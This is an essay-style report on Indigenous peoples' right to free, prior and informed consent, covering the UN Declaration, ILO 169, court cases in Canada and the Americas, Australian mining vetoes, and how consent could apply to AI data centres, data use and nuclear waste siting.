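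A refusal needs as careful a record as an agreement. A people may reject the project itself, or may withhold consent for now because the information was poor or the talks were rushed. If the record doesn't give the reason, a company can treat the refusal as an invitation to keep asking.

The last step applies well to AI. The Expert Mechanism holds that a general statement of consent is inadequate if it leaves out a project's later phases. Consent to a data centre would therefore not cover a second building, and consent to an AI system should not cover a retrained version.

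### Which texts make consent a condition

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) is a UN General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty does. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), usually called ILO Convention 169.

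| Provision | Subject | What the state must do | If the people refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration, Article 10 | Moving a people off its land | Obtain consent | The move may not happen |
| UN Declaration, Article 29(2) | Storing hazardous materials on its land | Take effective measures to ensure that none happens without consent | The storage may not happen |
| UN Declaration, Article 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect a people | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent | The text gives no answer |
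| UN Declaration, Article 32(2) | Projects affecting its land or resources | The same, before approving the project | The text gives no answer |
| ILO 169, Article 6 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect a people directly | Consult with the objective of reaching agreement or consent | The state may proceed |
| ILO 169, Article 16 | Moving a people off its land | Seek consent | The state may proceed after following procedures set by national law, with a public inquiry where appropriate |

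The disagreement is mainly over the words "in order to obtain". On one reading, a state that sincerely tries to win agreement has done its duty even if it fails. Articles 10 and 29(2) support this reading because they make consent a condition, so governments clearly knew how to do that when they wanted to. On the other reading, the state must actually obtain consent, because there would be little point in requiring it to seek consent before approving a mine if it could approve the mine without it. The wording fits the first reading better, but later interpretation has moved some way towards the second.

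Like its text, the drafting history of ILO 169 supports a right to consultation rather than a veto. Indigenous groups asked for the words "consent and control", but government and business representatives offered "consultation and participation" instead, according to Indigenous Foundations' *ILO Convention 169*. The convention can still help where the Escazú Agreement does not. Brazil has ratified ILO 169, so in their dispute over TikTok's data centre the Anacé could rely on Article 6, which would entitle them to consultation aimed at agreement.

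Most data centres would come under Article 32(2) of the Declaration. A site that stores hundreds of tonnes of diesel for its generators might also come under Article 29(2), on hazardous materials, although the Declaration does not define that term. Article 19 is not limited to land, so it could cover a welfare agency's decision to use AI on Indigenous claimants. If the agency uses the same system nationwide, a people's refusal would most sensibly exempt only its own members, because stopping the system everywhere would let one people decide for all other claimants.

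### The dispute over the word "veto"

The Saramaka are a people in Suriname whose ancestors escaped from slavery. Between 1997 and 2004, the state granted at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions in their territory. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state could restrict the Saramaka's property rights for a legitimate purpose, but not in a way that endangered their survival as a people. Every development plan in the territory required consultation with the Saramaka, a reasonable share of the benefits for them, and an independent impact assessment. For large projects with a major impact, the state also had to obtain their consent.

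A refusal therefore binds the state if the project is big enough, but the judgment sets no size threshold. If a ministry grants twenty concessions that each cover 2 percent of a territory, each may look small even though together they cover 40 percent. The Expert Mechanism addresses this by counting the cumulative effects of earlier projects.

Many governments deny that FPIC is a veto. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 143 votes to 4. The four countries that voted against it, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have all since endorsed it. When the United States did so in 2010, it said it understood FPIC to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement.

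The Expert Mechanism takes a position between these governments and an absolute veto. It holds that a people may withhold consent, and that a project needs their consent when it is likely to have a significant, direct impact on their lives or land. It also thinks that arguing about a "veto" undermines FPIC. A state that proceeds after a refusal enters what the Expert Mechanism calls a "legal grey area", where it must prove that overriding the people's rights is necessary and proportionate. Profit or public revenue alone would not justify overriding them.

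Some Indigenous leaders avoid the word "veto", but for different reasons from governments. Ken Kyikavichik, a Gwich'in grand chief, told Canadian parliamentarians in June 2024 that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is shared decision-making and not a veto (openparliament.ca, 2024). He wanted governments and industry to talk to Indigenous governments early and often. Brenda Gunn, a law professor, told a parliamentary committee that Indigenous peoples do have a right to say no, but that the purpose of FPIC is to protect their other rights (transcript on openparliament.ca). "Veto" also suggests that the decision belongs to the government and that the people can only obstruct it, which anyone who believes the people has its own authority over the land would dispute.

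Someone can reject the word "veto" and still hold that a government may not ignore a refusal. High Country News reports that Hernán Eloy Malaver Santi, president of the Sarayaku people in Ecuador, told a UN forum that their protocol forbids mining and logging without consent and binds the state.

Much of the practical difference depends on who has to go to court first. If the government needs a judge's permission to override a refusal, the Indigenous people has a veto that a court can override. If the government can approve the project and wait to be sued, it has set the refusal aside on its own, at least for now. The state may have the burden of proof in court, but much of the building may be done by then, as at Mochovce.

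### Four Canadian cases

Section 35 of Canada's constitution protects the rights of Aboriginal peoples, and the courts have spent decades working out what governments owe them.

In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Haida claimed title to their land but had not yet proved it. British Columbia had let the forestry company Weyerhaeuser take over a licence to log on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off the coast, without the Haida's consent. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult a people as soon as it knows they may have a right that its decision could harm. How deeply it must consult depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. A weak claim and a minor effect may require only notice and discussion, while a strong claim and a grave effect call for deep consultation and perhaps changes to the project. The court said that the duty to consult does not give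 a people with an unproven claim a veto. It also held that the duty belongs to the government, not the company.

In *Tsilhqot'in* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised the Tsilhqot'in's title to more than 1,700 square kilometres of British Columbia. Proven title gives a people the right to decide how their land is used. A government that wants to use the land without their consent must show that it consulted them, that it has a compelling and substantial objective, and that the intrusion is proportionate. The government also may not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefit.

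The court also warned that if a people proves title after a project has gone ahead without its consent, the government may have to cancel the project. This gives developers a reason to seek consent from a people that cannot yet insist on it. Few peoples can easily prove title, since the Tsilhqot'in trial alone took 339 days.

The next question was whether the UN Declaration adds anything to these rules. British Columbia passed an act to implement the Declaration in 2019, and the federal parliament passed one in 2021. *Kebaowek* (2025) tested the federal act. Canada's nuclear regulator had licensed a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario, over the objections of Kebaowek First Nation. The regulator wrongly thought it had no power to consider the Declaration, as Mandell Pinder's *Kebaowek First Nation v Canadian Nuclear Laboratories 2025, FC 319* describes.

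The Federal Court quashed the regulator's decision, but it also held that FPIC is not a veto (Fasken, *The Federal Court Finds that FPIC is Not a Veto*, 2025). OKT Law (2025) explains that the court required robust, deep consultation that takes account of the First Nation's own laws. The finding that there is no veto is striking because the case involved hazardous waste, where the Declaration's wording is strictest and makes consent a condition. According to Torys (2026), the court used the Declaration as an "interpretive aid" to the existing duty to consult.

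*Kebaowek's Win at the Federal Court is being Appealed* gives September 2026 as the deadline for the new consultation. Persaud reports in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* that in 2026 the court upheld a separate ruling against the Chalk River site's permit under the Species at Risk Act. Any delay at the site could therefore have at least two legal causes.

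*Gitxaala* (2025) tested the British Columbian act. The province let people register mineral claims online without anyone first consulting the First Nations whose territory the claims covered, and Gitxaala Nation and Ehattesaht First Nation sued. In 2023 a trial judge agreed that the province had a duty to consult them, but did not accept that the act made the Declaration enforceable in court. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled 2–1 that the act did make it enforceable, and that the mineral claims system was inconsistent with Article 32(2).

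MiningWatch Canada's *Supreme Court of Canada Approves MiningWatch Intervention in Gitxaała Challenge* (2026) describes the ruling as finding that the mining rules violate the requirement for consent. That slightly overstates the ruling, because Article 32(2) requires a state to consult in order to obtain consent, and British Columbia had not even asked. The ruling did not decide what would happen if the province asked properly and Gitxaala refused.

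### British Columbia's law in December 2026

The province appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which agreed to hear the case. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* (2026) warns that the case raises questions about how secure early-stage mineral rights are. Voters may settle part of the matter before the court does. David Eby, then premier, had already caused outrage by trying to change the act (Waters, 2026, *B.C.'s DRIPA drama, explained*). Both main parties then spoke against it during the autumn election campaign (Waters, 2026, *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*).

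The Conservatives won and plan to repeal the act. The new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, has asked the Supreme Court to delay hearing the DRIPA case until after the spring legislative session, arguing that repeal would make the issues moot (Powless, 2026, *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case*). A First Nations leader warned that repeal could have "disastrous" consequences (Depner, 2026, *Les Premières Nations sont disposées à collaborer avec la Colombie-Britannique*).

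Repeal would remove the basis for the ruling in *Gitxaala* that the province's laws must be consistent with the Declaration. It would also remove the province's power under the act to make its decisions conditional on a First Nation's consent. British Columbia used that power in an agreement with the Tahltan on the Eskay Creek mine. Follett Hosgood (2026), in *Amidst DRIPA Criticism, BC Claims a Win for Collaborative Decision-Making*, reports that the mine's approval was the first consent-based decision with a First Nation. Such a consent requirement is much closer to a veto than anything the courts ordered in 2025.

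The duty to consult and the rules on proven title would survive, because they come from the constitution, which a province cannot repeal. Courts are still enforcing them. *Court quashes B.C. mine's substantial start determination, orders consultation* (Powless, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge sent back a decision that had let the proposed KSM mine keep its environmental approval, and ordered "deep consultation" with the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation. A people that wants its refusal to bind future governments should therefore prefer a constitutional right or proven title to an ordinary statute.

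### Why the right belongs to peoples

The Expert Mechanism bases free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) mainly on self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself and control its resources. Many Indigenous peoples governed their land before the present state existed, and some made treaties with the newcomers that explicitly referred to consent. Colonial powers later justified taking land with racial theories under which Indigenous peoples could not own it. FPIC is partly a remedy for that, so the Expert Mechanism regards it as a collective right of the people, which no individual member can exercise.

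A people with title to its land can claim the right to refuse a project there because the land is its own, without proving that the project would be dangerous. A homeowner can refuse to let a company build in the garden on much the same grounds. Residents who object to police cameras on a public street never had separate authority over the street, so they have to rely on the harm the cameras may do or the power the cameras give the police.

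The right extends beyond peoples who were there before colonisation. The Saramaka are Maroons, descendants of people who arrived in Suriname as slaves and escaped. The Inter-American Court protected them as a tribal people with their own customs and a collective tie to their territory. ILO 169 also covers tribal peoples who are not Indigenous. More recently, a court in Suriname halted development on about 535,000 hectares of rainforest at the request of twelve Indigenous and Maroon groups, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Suriname court approves injunction*.

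By the same reasoning, a fishing village that has managed a bay under its own rules for centuries has a fairly good claim to be asked for consent. An ordinary town beside a planned data centre has a weaker claim because, although it has a territory and a council, the state gave the council its powers. Welfare claimants have no shared territory and usually no institution that could decide for them. Governments drew a similar line in 2018, when the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the rights of peasants. It requires states to consult peasants and seek their "support" rather than their "consent".

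### Should other affected publics have it?

Supporters of a broader right can point out that other communities have also had decisions imposed on them. A poor district that gets one unwanted facility after another may have little more influence than an Indigenous people whose land claim the state ignores. Dialogue Earth's *Q&A* with Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian environmental activist, describes FPIC as best practice for local communities of all kinds. Ibrahim's own proposal is narrower. It would require Indigenous peoples' consent for any AI system, policy or infrastructure project that affects them, their data or their territories, including data centres, mining for the hardware and the collection of traditional knowledge.

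The objection is that extending free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to everyone would weaken it for the peoples who already have it. Governments are unlikely to give every affected neighbourhood a power to refuse, so they would probably redefine FPIC as consultation, which they could offer to everyone. The protocol that Coc describes in Belize had already moved towards consultation, even though it applied only to the Maya.

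Extending the right to other affected communities could also set one group's consent against another's. Suppose a company plans a data centre on land belonging to an Indigenous people of 800, next to a town of 20,000 that wants the jobs. If both groups count only as "affected communities", the company can hold a joint vote and report overwhelming consent even if every Indigenous person voted no, which would leave the Indigenous people worse off than they were before the extension.

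The objection is much weaker against extending the procedure, because nobody loses if a town also gets early notice, money for independent advice and protection from threats. Making the town's refusal binding needs its own justification, such as severe and irreversible harm or a decision-maker with a conflict of interest, and preferably its own name in the law. The law should also provide that the town's agreement can never substitute for the Indigenous people's. In the example, the company would need consent from the 800 whatever the 20,000 decided.

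## What Indigenous consent rules have stopped or changed

Australia has two laws about mining on Indigenous land, and only one lets the traditional owners refuse mining. Land councils in the Northern Territory work under both and deal with many of the same companies, so comparing the two laws gives a fair idea of what a right to refuse adds.

The Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976 lets traditional owners refuse exploration for minerals, oil and gas. Justice Woodward, whose royal commission led to the act, said that withholding the right to prevent mining would "deny the reality of their land rights", as quoted in the Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production*.

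The Native Title Act 1993 applies across Australia to land where Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people still hold rights under their own laws and customs. They can negotiate over mining, but if the talks fail, a tribunal decides. AustLII's *Native Title Law* describes the lack of a veto as a significant compromise that Indigenous negotiators made with the government of the day.

### How the two laws work

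Under the 1976 act, a company that wants to explore first asks the Territory's mining minister for permission to negotiate. It then has three months to send a detailed proposal to the land council, the public body that acts for the owners. The council holds meetings where the company can explain its plans. The council may consent only if the owners understand the terms and agree to them as a group. According to the Environmental Defenders Office, if the council refuses, no mining company can apply to explore there for five years. The owners can restart talks sooner.

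The owners get only one chance to refuse, before exploration begins. If they agree and the company finds something, they can negotiate the terms of a mine but cannot stop it. They therefore have to decide when they know least about the mine. They also have to think hard about a mine that will probably never be built. The Northern Territory Government's *Submission to the Inquiry* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that one exploration licence in a thousand leads to a significant mine.

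The Territory government, which wanted more exploration, proposed letting the two sides agree to postpone the decision about mining. It thought some companies would give up the certainty of a mine to get onto the land sooner. A later veto can also suit a developer if it makes people more willing to agree to the first step.

The federal government can override a refusal. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment (No. 3)* (1987) allows a licence without the owners' consent if a proclamation declares that the national interest requires it. The register's 2023 version of the act still has a section on national interest cases. Architecture & Design's *Why most Aboriginal people have little say* (2020) reports that the federal government had never overridden a veto "as far as we know".

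Native title holders have much less control over exploration. A government can announce that it will use an "expedited procedure", which gives native title holders four months to object. If nobody objects, or the objection fails, the government can grant an exploration licence without negotiating. For a mining lease, the parties must negotiate in good faith for at least six months, after which any of them can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to decide.

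| | Land Rights Act 1976 | Native Title Act 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Aboriginal freehold land, about half the Northern Territory | Native title land, now over half of Australia |
| Exploration | The owners can refuse | The holders can usually only object |
| Mining | The owners negotiate terms but cannot refuse | The holders negotiate for at least six months |
| If there is no agreement | No exploration licence; an arbitrator can settle disputed terms | The tribunal decides |
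| After a refusal | No new application for five years, unless the owners reopen talks | The government may propose the same lease again |
| Override | A proclamation in the national interest | A federal minister may overrule the tribunal |

### How often the answer is no

Traditional owners use their veto regularly. The Central Land Council, which covers the southern part of the Northern Territory, consented to 35 exploration applications in 2005–06 and refused 15, while companies withdrew another 18. The year before, it consented to 46 and refused 29. The figures for 2019–24 come from the council's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024).

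| Who decided, and when | Allowed | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Land Council, 2004–05 | 46 | 29 | 39% |
| Central Land Council, 2005–06 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| All Northern Territory land councils, five years from 2007 | 133 | 123 | 48% |
| Central Land Council, 2019–24 | 24 | 14 | 37% |
| National Native Title Tribunal, 1994 to June 2024 | 194 | 6 | 3% |

The third row is slightly rough, because it compares licences the government granted with applications the owners refused, and some of those licences may rest on earlier consents. The last row, from the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026), counts disputed "future acts", the legal term for things such as mining leases that would affect native title. Its six refusals came in only three rulings.

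The two kinds of refusal rate measure different things. Traditional owners consider every application that reaches a decision, including many they are happy with, while the tribunal rules only on cases where the parties failed to agree. Yet the tribunal refuses a far smaller share, partly because native title holders rarely ask it to refuse. By May 2009, more than fifteen years after the act came into force, they had pressed for an outright refusal in only three inquiries. They may have expected to lose, as may the opponents in Alder who never sought a vote.

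Licence numbers also suggest that the veto constrains companies. In the five years from 2007, the Territory government granted 133 exploration licences on Aboriginal land and 1,419 on other land, although the two areas are about the same size. Obtaining a licence took about 54 months on Aboriginal land and nine months elsewhere. The government blamed the process, since the same companies and land councils reach agreements on native title land. But the Central Land Council says the Territory applies the expedited procedure to every exploration licence, and so grants most of them without any engagement with native title holders.

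Refusals account for only part of the gap, because a slow and expensive veto procedure also stops some projects that nobody has refused. In January 2013, 815 applications were outstanding on Aboriginal land, and in June 2024 the Central Land Council alone had 306 under negotiation. Some companies do not turn up to meetings the council has arranged for them, and others cannot afford the process. The Territory government cites a petroleum permit near the Daly River for which the negotiations would have cost an estimated $260,000. The exploration never went ahead, though the owners might have agreed to it.

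Withdrawn applications also make it hard to count how many projects the consent rules stopped. Companies withdrew between 42 and 61 applications in the Central Land Council's region in 2019–24, depending on which of the council's two tables is right about 2021–22. Some may have expected a refusal, and others may have run out of money or lost interest in the mineral.

A refusal can also cover part of a site. In one case the owners consented to exploration in one area and refused it in 19 others, so a single application became 20. The Territory government says that areas of this kind are often waterholes or sacred sites. The company got its licence and had to explore around them, which counts as "redesigned", although a simple tally would show 19 refusals and one consent. (The figure of 123 leaves out cases like this.)

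The veto has not ended mining on Aboriginal land. According to the Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements*, mines there produce more than 80 percent of the Territory's minerals by value. The council has an interest in presenting the law as good for business, but one of Australia's most productive gold mines does operate in the Tanami Desert under agreements with traditional owners.

### Jabiluka: consent that the owners could not take back

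The owners' single chance to refuse caused trouble at Jabiluka, a uranium deposit on the land of the Mirarr people. A Federal Court of Australia judgment records that Kakadu National Park surrounds the site and an Aboriginal land trust received most of it in June 1982. The Northern Land Council consented to a mine that year, after the Mirarr's elders came under what the Mirarr have long described as heavy pressure. When Energy Resources of Australia (ERA) started digging a tunnel in 1998, the senior traditional owner, Yvonne Margarula, opposed the mine but could not withdraw the consent.

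The Mirarr called for a blockade, which thousands of people joined over eight months, and UNESCO considered listing Kakadu as a World Heritage site in danger. The Mirarr also used their one remaining formal power, which was to refuse ERA permission to process the ore at its existing mill nearby. Building a second mill would have cost much more, when uranium prices were low. Work stopped in 1999, and ERA later filled in the tunnel. In 2005 it agreed by contract not to mine Jabiluka without the Mirarr's consent, which gave them the later veto that the act does not provide. In 2024 the Territory government, on federal advice, refused to renew the lease.

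The Jabiluka mine is graded "stopped", but the veto in the 1976 act did not stop it. The protests, the refusal over the mill and the low price of uranium all contributed, and it is hard to say whether any one of them would have been enough. The Territory government's submission cites Jabiluka to explain why a company would be reluctant to go ahead with a mine if the owners consented and then changed their minds. This is fairly good evidence of the owners' influence, because the government was arguing for more exploration and had no reason to exaggerate that influence.

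### Why native title holders usually settle

The Law Reform Commission found that native title holders are under great pressure to accept whatever a company offers, because they expect to do worse at the tribunal. They have to produce most of the evidence if they want the tribunal to refuse a lease or attach conditions. The tribunal cannot order the company to share its income with them, and people generally assume that it cannot order other payments either. In theory the holders can claim compensation from the government later, but by March 2026, after 32 years, that scheme had not paid anyone for a future act.

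In the earlier bargaining example, a company would gain 100 from a project that would cost the holders 40. Suppose that the tribunal allows 97 percent of projects and never orders a payment. If the talks fail, the company can expect to gain 97, so it has no reason to pay more than 3 for an agreement. The holders can expect to lose 38.8, so they would do better to accept any payment above 1.2.

| If the talks fail | The least the holders should accept | The most the company should pay |
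|---|---|---|
| The holders can refuse | 40 | 100 |
| A tribunal allows 97% of projects and orders no payment | 1.2 | 3 |
| A tribunal allows 97% of projects and orders the company to pay 40 | 40 | 41.8 |
| A tribunal allows half of projects and orders the company to pay 40 | 40 | 70 |

Real companies often pay more than the second row suggests, because a tribunal case takes time and they may have to work beside the holders for decades. A group with an unusually strong case also has a better chance than 3 percent. Still, the example shows why a right to negotiate is worth little if one side can win by waiting. The third row shows that a power to order compensation would protect the holders from loss but give them little of the gain. They need a real chance of stopping the project to get a substantial share of the gain.

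Many native title holders cannot even negotiate. The Commission gives the example of a government that lets a farmer start a cotton plantation on a pastoral lease, where native title can exist alongside the farmer's rights. The plantation would stop the holders from using that land, but the government only has to notify them and let them comment.

### Lake Disappointment

The National Native Title Tribunal first refused a mining lease on 27 May 2009. Holocene, a subsidiary of Reward Minerals, wanted to extract potash (a fertiliser ingredient) from Lake Disappointment (Kumpupintil to the Martu people), a salt lake in the Western Australian desert. According to the tribunal's *Future act determination* (2009), the company would have pumped brine from a long trench in the lake bed into evaporation ponds and harvested the salts for 40 to 50 years. It expected to employ about 60 people.

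In Martu belief, cannibal beings live in a world beneath the lake and attack trespassers. An anthropologist told the tribunal that the lake had almost certainly been the largest no-go area in the Martu homelands. Elders testified through interpreters on their own land, at the community of Jigalong.

Holocene could point out that the Martu had approved limited exploration on parts of the lake in 2006 and had later reached an agreement in principle on the mine itself. The Martu's commercial adviser had issued a press release saying that the traditional owners fully supported the project. The tribunal accepted that some Martu were willing to contemplate mining there. It also found that the lease would have little effect on their physical use of the land, since they hardly used that part of it.

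The tribunal refused the lease anyway. The lake was extremely important to the Martu, and the tribunal gave more weight to their wishes about how to manage it than to the mine's economic benefits. It did not treat their earlier willingness to bargain as permission. This principle is important for anyone negotiating with a deployer, because people have a reason not to talk at all if they fear that every concession will be used against them.

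Holocene asked the federal attorney-general to overrule the tribunal in the interest of the nation or of Western Australia, but the attorney-general let the refusal stand. In late 2011 the Martu and Reward Minerals signed an agreement that allowed the project, and the state granted the lease the following year. The company was then slow to develop the mine.

The refusal delayed the lease by about three years and probably also earns the grade "paid for". If Holocene had won in 2009, the tribunal could not have made the company share its income with the Martu, so any share they obtained in 2011 was money Holocene could have kept. Comparing the 2011 agreement with the terms the two sides discussed in 2008 would show whether the Martu also improved on those terms. For the Martu, a binding refusal was useful mainly because it let them consent later on terms they accepted.

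### What the Law Reform Commission wants to change

The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Final Report* (2026), which reached parliament on 24 June, makes 86 recommendations. Those on negotiation would bring native title law much closer to consent with an override.

The tribunal could allow a project without the holders' agreement only if it were satisfied that conditions or other measures would effectively and fairly redress the harm. If no such measures would do so, it could allow the project only to meet "the just and most compelling requirements of the nation". At present it weighs the holders' wishes against the economic benefits and may give each as much weight as it likes.

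After three months, the holders could ask for an early refusal of a project that had no reasonable prospect of passing the test, instead of negotiating over it for a year. Companies would have to wait twelve months instead of six before going to the tribunal. The tribunal could order payments, including a share of the income. After a refusal, the government could not propose a similar project for five years without the tribunal's permission.

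In the bargaining example, the power to order payments moves the parties from the second row to the third, and the stricter test moves them towards the fourth. How far depends on what the tribunal would accept as effective redress. If a promise to fence off a sacred site were enough, the tribunal might still approve nearly everything. A lot would also depend on how it interpreted "the nation", because a government could describe almost any large mine or AI data centre as a national need.

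Companies are likely to object to the longer negotiations. The Association of Mining and Exploration Companies told the Commission that the costs of the right to negotiate were already becoming prohibitive. The Commission thinks its other reforms, such as standard rules of conduct and help from mediators, would make agreements cheaper to reach. That is plausible, but the Territory's experience with the 1976 act suggests that deadlines and procedures meant to speed up negotiations may do little. The act has had a 22-month negotiating period since 2007, yet five years later owners still took almost 32 months on average to refuse.

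### How consent failed in the Philippines, Peru and Norway

The Philippines has required Indigenous peoples' consent to mining on their ancestral land since 1997, and a government commission certifies that they have given it. As written, this law is stronger than either Australian law. At Mount Canatuan, on the island of Mindanao, the mining company TVI relied on the approval of a council of elders that the commission had helped to set up. Timuay Jose Anoy, the traditional leader of the Subanon people there, rejected both the council and the mine. In 2007 the Subanon's customary court ruled that the council was illegitimate. TVI admitted wrongdoing and took part in a cleansing ritual in 2011, after years of mining.

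The veto failed because the Subanon's own institutions did not get to decide who could use it. Requiring more signatures or a larger majority would not have helped, since the council would have supplied them. Letting the customary court rule on the council's authority before the commission certified anything might have helped.

Peru's law is more explicit about who decides. Peru passed its statute on prior consultation in 2011, two years after more than 30 people died in clashes at Bagua over laws that Indigenous groups said opened up their land. An agreement between the state and an Indigenous people binds both, but if they do not reach one, the state agency decides.

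In Peru, late consultation further weakens Indigenous peoples' influence over mining projects. The government has granted mining concessions without consulting them first, waiting instead until a later permit, often the last one before work starts. By then the company has spent money on the site and officials have approved much of the project. Indigenous peoples can still obtain binding promises about water or jobs, but they are negotiating over how the project will go ahead.

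Sámi reindeer herders in Norway won in court too late to prevent the construction of two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula. In October 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the wind farms' licences were invalid because the turbines violated the herders' right to practise their culture, but all 151 turbines were already running. The government had let construction continue even though a UN committee asked it in 2018 to suspend work at one of the sites while the committee considered the herders' complaint.

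The court did not order the turbines removed. Little happened until early 2023, when young Sámi activists blocked the entrances to government ministries in Oslo. The herders reached settlements in December 2023 and March 2024 that left the turbines in place. The southern group receives about 7 million kroner (roughly $650,000) a year, extra winter grazing land, and a veto over wind power in the area after the current licence runs out.

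Fosen is therefore graded "paid for", even though the herders won on the law. Like Greenpeace at Mochovce, they had no order stopping work while the case was pending. They got a real veto only as part of what they received for not insisting on the judgment, and they cannot use it for about two decades.

### Data centres on Indigenous land

Indigenous peoples are now dealing with data centres much as they have dealt with mines, and most of these disputes are too recent to grade with confidence. The Anacé filed a complaint asking the authorities to cancel TikTok's $10 billion data centre in Brazil, arguing that nobody had consulted them properly and that officials had dismissed their concerns about water. Mongabay reported in 2026 that the case had made no progress, so the outcome is "unchanged" so far.

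Roberto Anacé, one of their leaders, told Mongabay that the project had already divided relatives and caused fights. Such divisions may make it harder for a people to agree on later decisions, even if they win their case.

Some tribes in the United States have used their own powers as governments instead of depending on a state to consult them. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoria on data centres. Because a moratorium refuses projects in advance, the tribe does not have to find the money to oppose each one separately, and a company cannot wear it down with repeated offers. But it is hard to tell whether these moratoria have stopped anything without knowing which companies wanted to build there.

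A tribe's moratorium also has no force beyond its jurisdiction, but a data centre built nearby can still affect the tribe, whose members may end up paying for the power lines that serve it. Cheyenna Morgan, who coordinates the coalition Stop Data Colonialism, told Mongabay that her community near a planned Meta data centre in Tulsa was already paying more for electricity and expected further increases.

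The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta has taken a different approach by planning a 650-megawatt data centre in which it will own a 51 percent stake. The centre would use an idle power plant. A majority owner can normally outvote its partner, so the nation may have more say over how the centre runs than a veto at the start would have given it. This depends on the contract, however, because minority partners and lenders often insist on a right to block major decisions, which could include changing the cooling system or limiting the hours of operation.

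Ownership also changes the nation's incentives. It would lose money whenever the centre stood idle, whereas a neighbour would only weigh the noise and emissions against whatever the company offered. The nation cannot consent on behalf of other First Nations that share the same air or water, and they have no stake in the profits. If the project goes ahead, the grade will depend on whether the outside investors would have built it without giving up a majority. They were probably constrained if they needed the nation's site or political support, but not if the nation simply bought its share at the market price as an investment.

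At the UN Expert Mechanism's meeting in July 2026, many delegates wanted data centres to comply with free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Rochelle Diver, of the International Indian Treaty Council, went further and supported a moratorium. Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, pointed out that her homeland has no data centres but still suffers from the climate change that their energy use contributes to. Consent rules cannot solve that problem, because only the people whose land a project would use have the right to refuse it, while a data centre's emissions affect everyone.

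### Māori control over data and AI systems

Delegates at the same meeting considered it equally important to stop AI companies from taking Indigenous knowledge without consent. Land law does not help much with that, because a company can train a model on recordings of a language without going near the people who speak it.

Māori organisations in New Zealand have done some of the most detailed work on consent to data use. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori-led body, has written a data governance model and an AI governance framework, and Mongabay reports that leaders from 85 tribal nations meet every quarter to make sure the work reflects their priorities. Te Kāhui Raraunga also advises tribal leaders on what to consider before signing an agreement about a data centre. These documents are useful to a tribe that already has something to bargain with, such as a site or an archive, but a company or government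 agency can ignore them if it hasn't signed up to them and needs nothing from the tribe.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, did have something to bargain with, because it held recordings donated by speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. It used them to build speech recognition for the language. It turned down companies that wanted the data, and those companies did not get the recordings. Others can use the material only under a licence that requires them to benefit Māori.

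Te Hiku could refuse access to its own archive, but this did not stop others from building similar systems. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on data that included more than a thousand hours of te reo Māori collected from the internet. Te Hiku had no power over recordings already online, and it could not make OpenAI remove them from a model that anyone could download.

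Traditional owners in the Northern Territory can refuse exploration because a company needs a government licence, which cannot be granted without their consent. Training a speech model requires no licence, but a law could create a similar point of control if it required government agencies to buy only those Māori-language systems whose developers can show that they had permission to use the data. The law would not affect private use, but it would give developers who want public contracts a reason to ask permission first.

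## Putting a facility to a binding local vote: nuclear waste and AI data centres

Finland and Sweden let municipalities refuse a nuclear facility, and in each country one municipality has agreed to take spent reactor fuel, the most dangerous waste the country produces. The fuel must be kept away from people for about 100,000 years. Data centres are far less dangerous, but nearly all the American towns that voted on them in 2026 chose to limit them.

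### Two councils that agreed to bury nuclear waste

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company needed a "decision-in-principle" from the government before it could build a nuclear facility. The government could not grant one unless the local council was in favour, and parliament then had to confirm the decision. The council therefore had a veto, which no minister or court could override on the grounds that the project was important.

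Posiva, a company that Finland's nuclear operators set up to bury their waste, studied four sites in detail in the 1990s. In 1999 it applied to build a repository at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, where two reactors were already running. Eurajoki had earlier opposed a repository, but its council dropped that position in 1994. The same year, parliament banned the export of nuclear waste, so the waste had to stay in Finland.

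Posiva agreed to lease and restore a manor house that the municipality of Eurajoki owned, and to lend Eurajoki money for a new home for elderly people. Eurajoki could also expect property tax from the site for decades. Before the council voted, Posiva published an environmental assessment covering all four sites, and the nuclear safety regulator gave its preliminary view. The council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. Posiva has since built the repository, and in 2024 began a trial run using canisters with no spent fuel in them.

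Swedish municipal councils can veto a nuclear waste repository, but the government can override the veto if the project is of the utmost national importance. It may not do so if another municipality has a suitable site and is likely to accept the repository. The government has never used the override for a spent fuel repository.

When SKB, the nuclear operators' waste company, began looking for a disposal site in Sweden, protesters met its drilling crews. At Kynnefjäll in the west, residents kept watch for two decades to keep the crews out. In 1992 SKB changed its approach and invited every municipality in the country to volunteer for a study. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, took part and then held referendums on whether to continue. About 70 percent voted no in Storuman in 1995 and 54 percent in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both.

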